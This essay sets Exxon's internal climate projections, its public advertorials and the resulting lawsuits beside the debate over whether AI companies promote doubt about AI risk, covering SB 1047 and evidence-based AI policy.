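# The "Exxon knew" comparison: an oil company's climate science and what AI companies know about risk

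## How accurately Exxon's scientists projected global warming

"Exxon knew" is shorthand for the claim that scientists at the American oil company Exxon understood from the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but that the company and its allies later told the public the science was too uncertain to act on. Campaigners took up the phrase after two groups of reporters published what they had found in old company papers. Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer began their series *Exxon: The Road Not Taken* for the news site InsideClimate News on 16 September 2015, after eight months of interviews and archive work. The Los Angeles Times published *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* on 9 October, drawing on a year of research by a reporting project at Columbia University's journalism school. Exxon merged with Mobil, another oil company, in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

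Some writers on AI cite the case because they suspect that AI companies also know more about the dangers of their products than they admit. A group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk up future risks, whereas earlier industries sowed doubt.

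Both arguments lean on an account of what Exxon's staff knew, and on that point the evidence is unusually good.

### What the scientists told management

In July 1977, James Black, a scientific adviser in Exxon's research division, briefed the company's Management Committee, which consisted of the chairman, the president and the senior vice presidents. Black spoke from slides without a script. The following spring, after giving an updated version of the talk to a wider audience, he dictated the text that people now quote.

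*The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) reported that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm most of the earth by about 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. It projected that the doubling would come around 2075 if fossil fuel use grew roughly as Exxon's planners expected. Black wrote that, according to the thinking at the time, humanity had "a time window of five to ten years" before hard decisions about energy might become critical.

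Black openly acknowledged gaps in the science. Some biologists thought forest clearing had released at least as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels. The best model held cloud cover fixed and assumed the ocean could not store heat. He added that better knowledge might make the predictions more severe. Black drew all of this from recent scientific literature and talks with leading researchers, not from Exxon's own research.

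Henry Shaw, who ran Exxon's early carbon dioxide programme, argued in a company letter of December 1978 for a scientific team good enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". The first big project put instruments on a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, to measure how fast the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide. This mattered to Exxon because the faster the ocean took up the gas, the longer the oil business had before it must change. Exxon budgeted more than $1 million over three years for the tanker project. By the time it cancelled the project in 1982, it had already moved its effort to computer models. It had hired Brian Flannery, an astronomer from Harvard, and Andrew Callegari, a mathematician from New York University, to work on them. Callegari brought in his former colleague Martin Hoffert as a consultant.

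Exxon's scientists disagreed about how bad the warming would be. In August 1981 Werner Glass drafted a note for a senior vice president describing the changes likely by 2030 as "well short of catastrophic". His colleague Roger Cohen, who directed a theoretical laboratory at Exxon Research, thought this too reassuring. He answered that it was "distinctly possible" that the warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's people, because the climate responds to carbon dioxide with a lag of decades. But he accepted Glass's phrase as the best guess for 2030 itself. Critics of the company tend to omit this, as Justin Anderson complained to a Massachusetts court on ExxonMobil's behalf in *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* (2020).

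Cohen gave the clearest statement of the modellers' conclusions in a letter to Exxon's headquarters on 2 September 1982. He wrote that there was a "clear scientific consensus" that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3.0°C, give or take 1.5°C. He expected the doubling in the second half of the 21st century and the first unmistakable warming around 2000. He noted that the consensus was not unanimous and described his group's test of the most serious objection. Reginald Newell of MIT had argued that extra heat at the equator mostly evaporates water and so does little to raise temperatures. When Exxon's team added this mechanism to a simple climate model, the tropics warmed less but the poles warmed more, and the global average stayed within the consensus range.

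Cohen ended the letter by discussing whether to publish the research. He and his colleagues saw that reporters might seize on an oil company's climate findings and distort them. He recommended publishing anyway, arguing that Exxon's "ethical responsibility is to permit the publication of our research", and attached a timetable of conferences and journal submissions.

Two months later Marvin Glaser, an environmental affairs manager, sent 15 executives and managers a briefing on the greenhouse effect. He told them they could draw on it in discussions with outsiders but must not hand it out. The briefing projected that atmospheric CO2 would double around 2090, causing 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, and stated that limiting the effect "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion". As Anderson stressed, it also stated that there was as yet no unambiguous evidence of warming, that serious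 problems were unlikely before the late 21st century, and that changing energy use in the meantime would be premature. Exxon's managers therefore had a fairly accurate forecast along with advice to wait.

Exxon's researchers published at least three peer-reviewed papers in 1983 and 1984, two co-authored with Hoffert and one by Flannery alone. Hoffert and Flannery also wrote a longer study for a US Department of Energy volume in 1985.

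Exxon's Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, also used climate projections in its planning. Between 1986 and 1992, Ken Croasdale's team there used models from NASA and the Canadian Climate Centre and concluded that the ice-free drilling season in the Beaufort Sea could grow from two months to three and possibly five. Croasdale said in 1992 that this might cut the cost of exploratory drilling and construction by 30 to 50%, though higher seas and thawing ground would threaten platforms and pipelines. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had thought the science too uncertain to justify investment decisions, but he had still advised the company to allow for the bad outcomes.

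### Scoring the projections

After several years of argument over the wording of these papers, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes analyzed their graphs in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014 for projections, which are calculations of future warming based on assumed levels of carbon dioxide in the air over time. Seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers contained a total of 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and had reported the other four from outside research.

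The authors then used two tests to compare each projection with the temperatures that followed, from the year of the document to 2019 or the end of the projection, whichever came first.

The simpler test fits one straight line to the projected temperatures over time and another to the observed ones, then compares their slopes in degrees per decade. A projection counts as consistent with what happened if the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Of the six that failed, two forecast too much warming and four too little. Some of the 16 are high, low and central versions of a single forecast. Counting each graph or table once leaves 12 sets of projections, of which 10 (83%) passed. The study's much-quoted range of 63 to 83% comes from these two ways of counting.

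A forecaster can fail this test through no fault in the climate science. Someone who understood perfectly how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide might still misjudge how much coal and oil the world would burn. The second test therefore measures warming against the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that the added gas causes. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the authors calculated the forcing with a standard formula:

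forcing = 5.35 × ln(later concentration ÷ starting concentration)

Doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Dividing a projection's warming by its forcing and multiplying by 3.7 therefore gives the warming that would go with a doubling. The study compared that figure with the same figure for the real climate. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test, as did 9 of the 12 sets, which is 75% in both cases.

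Passing or failing is a coarse measure, and it favours vagueness, since a projection with wide error bars is harder to contradict. The authors therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no temperature change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no change)

As a hypothetical example, if the world warmed by 0.18°C per decade and a scientist had projected 0.20°C, the projection would be off by 0.02°C, while an assumption of no change would be off by 0.18°C. The projection's skill would be 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 89%. A perfect match scores 100%. A score below zero means that assuming no change would have been more accurate. A forecast of warming scores below zero only if it projects more than twice the warming that occurred.

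Here are some of the scores that Supran and colleagues report, on both measures:

| Projection | Whose model | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1977 | Outside scientists | −22% | −49% |
| Glaser briefing, 1982 | Exxon | 82% | 37% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, central case | Exxon and academic partner | 99% | 89% |
| Hoffert and Flannery, 1985, high carbon dioxide | Exxon and academic partner | 28% | 92% |
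| Average of all 16 | Mixed | 67% | 67% |
| Average of the company's own 12 | Exxon and ExxonMobil, mostly with academics | 72% | 75% |

Black's 1977 slide, the most famous of the documents, has the worst score. It extended a published temperature graph with the results of an outside model and projected far too much warming. His briefing shows that Exxon's leaders heard about the problem early, but not that they heard an accurate number. The good projections start in 1980.

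The two 1985 rows show why the second measure, warming relative to forcing, is useful. In the high case, Hoffert and Flannery assumed more carbon dioxide than the world went on to emit, so their temperatures ran too high, but they had the link between carbon dioxide and warming nearly right. Glaser's graph was close on temperature but poor on warming relative to forcing, which implies that two errors partly cancelled. Because of this, and because it narrowly failed the consistency test for warming over time, the graph is weaker evidence of understanding than its 82% score suggests.

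The company's average of 67% is close to the 69% that an earlier assessment found, on both measures, for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007. Average projected warming was 0.19°C per decade in those 18 and 0.20°C in the Exxon and ExxonMobil projections. Two of the 18 are also among the company's 16, but removing them makes almost no difference. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988, in testimony that made global warming front-page news, scored between 38% and 66% for warming over time.

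Supran and colleagues drew three more findings from the same files. One is that Exxon's scientists agreed with most of their field in expecting warming, not the new ice age that some people predicted in the 1970s. Another of Black's 1977 slides showed carbon dioxide pushing the earth into a "super-interglacial", hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The graph's time scale was too long for the researchers to score. Only about 14% of the relevant papers from 1965 to 1977 predicted cooling.

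The paper also examines 11 documents from 1979 to 1985 in which company scientists estimated when human-caused warming would be distinguishable from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

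Five company studies from 1982 to 2005 also imply a carbon budget, the amount of carbon that people can still emit while keeping warming below 2°C. The implied budget for 2015 to 2100 is 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 442 to 651 billion in a more recent estimate. The older range contains the newer one, but its top is almost three times its bottom, so this match is much weaker evidence of accuracy than the temperature scores.

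### How far the scores can be trusted

Of the 16 projections, the 12 that were Exxon's own came from only three modelling efforts: one calculation by its planners, seven runs of the 1985 model, and four runs of a later model that company scientists developed with academics. The projections are therefore not 16 independent forecasts, and a single good model can raise their average accuracy a lot. The other four projections were borrowed, one of them a 2001 IPCC projection, and including them lowers the company's average.

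The models were also simple. They balanced the heat entering and leaving the planet, without simulating winds and weather in three dimensions. The comparison was fair, because the outside projections came from models of the same general kind. But it tested only global average temperature, so it doesn't show whether Exxon's scientists were right about rainfall, farming or ice sheets, where much of the harm would occur.

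Nobody in 1982 could know that the central estimate would prove so close, and Cohen's range ran from 1.5 to 4.5°C. An executive could honestly have found that too wide to plan around. Supran and colleagues answer that the spread in the company's projections, about 21% either way, was similar to the 16% among independent scientists, and that it excluded zero warming. Company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. This seems the right reply to anyone who thinks the accuracy was luck, but it does less to establish what a prudent manager should have done with the forecast.

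Two of the study's three authors have a stake in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes have advised lawyers and co-written court briefs in climate lawsuits without pay, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported Supran's work on the study, also helped pay for the Columbia reporting project. The authors disclosed these ties, stated that Sher Edling had no part in the study, and published their data and code so that sceptics can recalculate the scores. Their description of the result is a better reason for caution. Supran called it the "nail-in-the-coffin" for ExxonMobil's defence in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). But skill scores measure only how accurate the projections were, and a charge of deceit also needs evidence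 about what the company told the public.

The scores show that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did, not that it held a secret. The science was largely public. President Lyndon Johnson had told Congress in 1965 that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the air worldwide, as an article in The New York Review of Books points out, and Black worked from published papers. Half of the 16 projections appeared in peer-reviewed publications, and the US Department of Energy published the most accurate of them in 1985, with an Exxon scientist as co-author. Outsiders could not see how seriously Exxon's own experts took the matter or what they were telling the company's leaders.

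## What Exxon and Mobil told the public, and what the courts have decided

Few people outside climate science read the papers that Exxon's researchers published, but many more saw the advertorials that Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, ran on the opinion page of The New York Times. These were paid advertisements written like opinion articles. The companies bought one every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, at a discounted price of about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 36 advertorials about climate change with what the two companies' staff had written elsewhere.

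### Counting the doubt

The study examined 187 documents and recorded whether each one acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real, human-caused, serious and solvable. Because scientists may reasonably doubt a conclusion before the evidence is in, the study excused documents up to 1990 for doubting that the world was warming, and documents up to 1995 for doubting that humans were the cause. The IPCC first reached these two conclusions in 1990 and 1995.

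| Documents | Number | Acknowledge that warming is real and human-caused | Acknowledge that it is serious | Doubt that it can be solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 80% | 35% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 83% | 60% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 45% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 14% | 64% |

The two "acknowledge" columns show percentages of the documents that took a position. Documents that mixed acknowledgement with doubt do not count as acknowledging. The last column shows percentages of all documents. Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. In a 1997 advertorial, published before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate emissions limits, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

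The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt, because all but two of the documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report. Without the allowance, only 17% of the internal documents that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. The peer-reviewed papers make a better comparison because many appeared in the same years as the advertorials. Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they kept only documents from overlapping dates.

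One author did all of the coding, and any coder could tell whether a text was a journal article or an advertisement. As a check, both authors independently coded 36 of the documents and agreed on 89% of the overall verdicts about human-caused warming. Changing a few disputed verdicts would still leave a large gap between the papers and the advertorials.

In 2020 Supran and Oreskes extended the work to 1,448 advertorials, and those on climate change again mostly expressed doubt. In *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget*, Supran (2024) counted at least 45 advertisements and other public statements by Mobil and ExxonMobil between 1996 and 2017 that contradicted mainstream science.

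The "solvable" column needs more careful reading than the others. Supran and Oreskes coded a document as doubting if it argued that cutting emissions would fail or would cost more than it was worth. Mobil's warnings that the Kyoto agreement would be "economy-wrecking" may have been exaggerated, but they were opinions about policy, and a company can hold those opinions and still fully accept the science.

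### Mobil's advertisements and Exxon's scientists

ExxonMobil objects that the study compares Exxon's internal papers with Mobil's advertisements. The companies were competitors until 1999, and all the advertorials in the 2017 sample from before then were Mobil's, including nine from 1997 alone that expressed doubt. Mobil could not have been hiding what only Exxon knew. This is a good objection to the pooled percentages, and it also weakens one of the study's examples. The study faults a 1996 advertorial for claiming that the cooling effect of particulates offsets greenhouse warming, and points out that company scientists had found this argument unconvincing in 1985. But those scientists worked for Exxon, and the advertorial was Mobil's. Mobil's claim was still wrong, and the IPCC had rejected it by 1995, but it did not contradict Mobil's own researchers.

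In their 2020 reply, Supran and Oreskes argued that both Exxon and Mobil took part in mainstream climate research and spread doubt, and that ExxonMobil continued to spread doubt after the merger. There is evidence for all of this. In 1995 Mobil helped write a climate science primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. The primer rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody yet knew what part man-made gases might play in warming.

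Exxon's own messages changed in 1988, the year James Hansen testified to Congress. In August, Joseph Carlson, a public affairs manager, drafted a company position that would "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. He also wanted Exxon to resist exaggeration that might lead to uneconomic development of other energy sources.

The following February, Duane Levine, a senior science manager, told Exxon's directors that the enhanced greenhouse effect was "still deeply imbedded in scientific uncertainty" (Levine, 1989, *Presentation to the Board of Directors of Exxon Corporation*). He also gave them a forecast of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, with "generally negative consequences", and warned that calls for immediate action could lead to "irreversible and costly Draconian steps", according to the Los Angeles Times. This presentation helps both sides. It shows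 that the directors heard the forecast, but also that they heard in private the same stress on uncertainty that the company later used in public, which makes it harder to argue that the doubt was only for show.

In 1990 a shareholder asked Exxon to plan for lower carbon dioxide emissions. The company answered that the facts and the projected effects were "very unclear", according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). In 1996 Exxon called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory" in a pamphlet. That claim goes well beyond stressing uncertainty, and Exxon's own modellers had described a scientific consensus 14 years earlier.

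The clearest case dates from 2000, after Exxon and Mobil had merged into one company. ExxonMobil ran an advertorial headed "Unsettled Science", which stated that scientists could not attribute recent warming to human causes. The IPCC had reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate five years earlier. ExxonMobil wrongly claimed that this finding had not been peer reviewed, although Haroon Kheshgi, its main climate scientist, had contributed to the chapter that reported it. The advertorial also used a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this use "very misleading" because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet. Also in 2000, Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, argued that the science was not yet good enough to make reasonable predictions or justify drastic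 measures.

Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, was still making a similar argument in 2015. He said that nobody really knew how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of greenhouse gases would differ from those of 450, "because the models simply are not that good". Supran compared this with a 1982 projection by Exxon's scientists, which implied that 600 parts per million would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450. Tillerson's statement does not quite contradict the projection, because he spoke of "climate effects" and the 1982 model projected only the average temperature. But he did not make that distinction, and few listeners would have guessed that the company had had a usable estimate of the warming for 33 years.

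### Paying other people to make the argument

The oil companies also worked through outside groups. Exxon, BP, Chevron and Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, as did the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. Supran reports that the coalition spent $13 million campaigning against the Kyoto agreement. In 1996 it circulated a briefing that falsely accused Ben Santer, an atmospheric scientist, of manipulating the IPCC's review process. Exxon, Chevron and the institute also helped write a plan, leaked in 1998, that defined victory as the point when average citizens "recognize uncertainties in climate science".

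According to Supran, between 1992 and 2017 ExxonMobil and its predecessors gave $39 million to 73 groups that denied climate science. The figure covers gifts to whole organisations, some of which worked on many other subjects, so it probably overstates how much went to climate campaigns. It leaves out advertising, lobbying and trade association dues.

In 2008 ExxonMobil promised to stop funding "several" policy groups whose position on climate change could "divert attention" from energy needs. Its spokesman Richard Keil said in 2015 that the company did not fund climate denial. In 2017 ExxonMobil gave $1.5 million to 11 groups that Supran classes as denying climate science. The 2008 promise covered only some groups, so these gifts did not necessarily break it, but they seem inconsistent with Keil's statement.

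### "Read all of these documents"

ExxonMobil's main answer is that it hid nothing. It lists more than 50 articles by its scientists since 1983, has put many of the disputed internal papers on its website, and has challenged the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". It also says its researchers' views developed along with the science.

Supran and Oreskes agree with this last point, writing that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. Their complaint is that it told different audiences different things. Half of the peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer, which suggests a readership of hundreds at most, while the advertorials reached millions. One man, Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications in the study. These papers are a good answer to the charge of a cover-up, but they don't excuse telling newspaper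 readers something different.

The company also says that its critics present well-meant internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. This is a fair reply to some uses of the documents, because staff at any large company will write memos arguing for delay or raising concerns about costs, and Exxon's files contain disagreements as well as warnings. But "Unsettled Science" was a paid public statement about what scientists could know, and the company's internal policy debates did not make it accurate. Supran adds that ExxonMobil, even in its formal critique of the research, did not dispute how any particular statement was classified.

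When the 2015 newspaper stories appeared, ExxonMobil called them "misleading" and "baseless" while its communications team was working out how to respond when "we actually don't dispute much of what these stories report". That line comes from 4,500 documents that Democrats in Congress released in 2024. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn’t Dispute The Findings* quotes the documents directly, though the outlet was reporting on the reception of its own work. One adviser, Pamela Kevelson, suggested that the company question why the reporters had interpreted the facts "so negatively". She was roughly accepting the facts and rejecting the conclusion, which a person can do honestly, but it is much harder to honestly call a story baseless while accepting its facts. ExxonMobil's spokesperson Elise Otten dismissed the release as "tired allegations" and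 said that climate change is real.

### What the courts have decided

ExxonMobil won the first big trial, in a suit that New York's attorney general filed in 2018 over what the company had told investors. ExxonMobil had said that it allowed for future climate policy by adding an assumed cost of carbon to its plans, and the state alleged that the company's planners actually used lower figures. At the end of the trial in 2019, the state dropped its two fraud counts, which would have required proof of intent, and proceeded under a state securities law that did not. Justice Barry Ostrager still ruled that the state had failed to show that ExxonMobil misled any reasonable investor. He stressed that this was a securities case and not a climate change case. The company can fairly cite the verdict against the claim that it cheated investors over carbon costs, but the judge did not rule on whether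 Exxon or Mobil had misled the public about climate science.

Massachusetts has brought a broader case, which is still going on. Its attorney general sued in October 2019 under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that ExxonMobil deceived investors about climate risk and consumers about its products. The company's main early defence was that the state was punishing it for its views on public policy, according to Claims Journal's *Exxon Calls Massachusetts Fraud Suit Punishment for Opinion* (2020). ExxonMobil relied on a state law that protects people from lawsuits over their efforts to petition the government.

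A trial judge rejected this in June 2021. The court found that ExxonMobil appeared to have aimed the statements at selling shares and fuel, not at influencing the government, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The state's highest court upheld the ruling, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The trial judge also held that the advertising claims need only allege that ExxonMobil's statements were misleading, not that they were false. These rulings allowed the case to continue but did not establish that the state's allegations are true. The trial judge also left open whether the constitutional right to free speech protects some of the statements.

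Since then the two sides have been fighting over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each must hand over relevant documents. In 2024 the court turned down most of ExxonMobil's requests for material about the attorney general's investigation. In 2025 it ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to produce two documents from its work for the company. ExxonMobil then asked for limits on the questioning of its witnesses, complaining of a "massive fishing expedition" across hundreds of topics, some going back almost 50 years, as Manganis (2026) reported in *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*.

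The state attached documents that the public had not seen to its April 2026 reply, and reporters wrote about them in October. SEJ's *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026) quotes a 1988 memo in which Frank Sprow of Exxon's corporate research department warned of "substantial negative impacts" if a worldwide consensus for action on greenhouse gases emerged. The memo shows that Exxon saw climate policy as a business threat in the same year Carlson drafted his advice on uncertainty.

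The most damaging testimony is about ExxonMobil's more recent research into making fuel from algae, which the company spent $175 million advertising. In 2017 one of its research officials emailed colleagues to caution them against suggesting that the technology was ready for a large-scale demonstration. Joseph Weissman, a company scientist in the algae programme, has testified about a 2018 press release on the technology's prospects. "All the clauses in there are patently false," he said. "And I told them so." *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) quotes the exchange. Regunberg is an outspoken supporter of the climate lawsuits, and the state chose which parts of the testimony to file, so ExxonMobil may still provide context that changes how those parts should be read. But Weissman's sworn statement that he told his employer its public claims were untrue is more direct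 evidence of deception than anything in the 2017 study.

Regunberg also highlights a 1992 paper about oil operations becoming cheaper as the Beaufort Sea warms. The paper adds little to the Canadian work that the Los Angeles Times had already reported.

The US Supreme Court may now decide how many such cases can go ahead. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, over the local costs of heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods, accusing the companies of causing climate damage and misleading people about it. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, and the companies appealed. In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from greenhouse gases emitted across the country and the world. The justices added the question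 of whether they have the power to hear the case at this stage.

The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and appeared divided, as Ford (2026) reported in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. Only eight justices are taking part, because Samuel Alito withdrew, and a tie would leave the Colorado decision standing. The court had not ruled by early December. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the outcome, according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. If the companies win, many of those claims could fail before a jury hears any evidence of deceit. Boulder will still have to prove its case in Colorado if it wins.

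The Philippines' Commission on Human Rights concluded in 2022 that large fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science, as Supran and colleagues note. Supran testified to the commission, which can investigate but cannot award damages.

### Intent and delay

Content analysis can show that a company told scientists one thing and newspaper readers another, but not why. An advertising department might never read the company's journal papers, or an executive might sincerely trust the sceptics over the company's own staff. Supran and Oreskes judged the advertorials misleading but declined to say whether they broke any law.

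Discovery can reveal more, including what the people who approved a statement had read and what their colleagues had told them. So far it has produced the best evidence of this kind for statements about algae. For the climate advertisements of the 1990s, the public record includes Carlson's advice to stress uncertainty and plenty of evidence that Exxon's scientists knew better. The record would be stronger with proof that whoever approved a particular advertisement believed it to be false. Even without that proof, I think a reasonable reader can infer from "Unsettled Science" and the company's role in the IPCC report it disputed that the company deliberately manufactured doubt, meaning that it promoted doubt beyond the evidence to delay regulation.

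The effect on policy is harder still to measure. The State Department told the Global Climate Coalition that President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto agreement "in part based on input from you", which is good evidence of influence. But the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, so Kyoto was unlikely to be ratified anyway. *Climate Fraud 101* (Carpenter and Allen, 2026), an advocacy group's collection of 101 industry documents, calls the industry's conduct "the most consequential corporate deception campaign in world history". Establishing that would require knowing what governments would have done if the companies had repeated in public what their scientists were writing in journals.

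## Whether AI companies promote doubt about AI risk

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known account of the tactic that Mobil and ExxonMobil used. They traced how a small group of American scientists, with ties to industry and conservative think tanks, disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. These scientists only had to persuade people that experts still disagreed, not prove that a product was safe, because the product stays on sale while a government waits for certainty.

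Kayser-Bril recounts that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence instead of directly attacking the findings on smoking and health. The next month, tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a council to fund independent scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the council had spent over $130 million by 1986, most of it on research unrelated to the health effects of smoking.

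Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that companies could make similar use of scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He found no campaign on the scale of tobacco's or oil's, but he thought one would work well, partly because many of the experts best placed to settle the argument worked for companies that might face regulation. Academics had also doubted superintelligence for decades without any industry money. And while climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence. Baum also noted that companies might do the reverse and voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, and critics now accuse AI companies of both.

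### Asking for more evidence

The argument over delay grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

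Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose about their models, so a government that waits for more evidence is waiting for information that the companies largely control. Researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

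Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer does it, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

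They also print three quotations without names and ask readers which came from the AI debate. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The AI quotation, from the Lofgren letter of 2024, is a complaint about a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The physicist Fred Singer, arguing against climate action in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

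The resemblance is striking but is weak evidence of bad faith. The doctor's sentence lacks credibility because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. Singer's is harder to condemn on its wording alone, because AI experts did disagree about catastrophic risk in 2024. When Supran and Oreskes scored the oil companies' documents, they likewise treated doubt about the human role in warming as reasonable up to 1995. Judging whether doubt is manufactured requires knowing what the evidence was and what the speaker knew. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context.

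They point out more specifically that five of the seventeen academics had company roles that their article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI businesses. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The omission from the article was a real failure, but it does not show that the argument was wrong.

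Bommasani and his co-authors have since conceded much of the historical point. When they restated their case in July 2025, they listed company ties and acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. They also asked governments to require more disclosure from AI companies and to protect outside researchers. Bommasani was a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. The report uses the oil industry's internal climate research as an argument for independent checks on companies' claims. It also counts prediction as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm.

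Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues also criticise, have changed their views less. They once wrote that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI was "not meaningful", because there were no past data to calibrate the estimate. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being superintelligent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human institutions will set the pace of change. They plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, for early warning. Calling for evidence on the disputed question and then collecting it is very different from what the tobacco council did.

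The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, and much of their remaining dispute is about which rules impose a small enough burden to adopt early. SB 1047 was a hard case because it combined safety plans and audits with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. So the demand for evidence delayed California's law by a year and kept the stricter duties out of it, but did not stop the state from acting.

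### Warnings instead of doubt

A bigger difficulty for the comparison with oil is that the leaders of several AI companies publicly warn of the danger themselves, whereas Mobil never bought an advertorial warning that oil might end civilisation. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Companies have also published alarming test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that in April 2025 OpenAI reported its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

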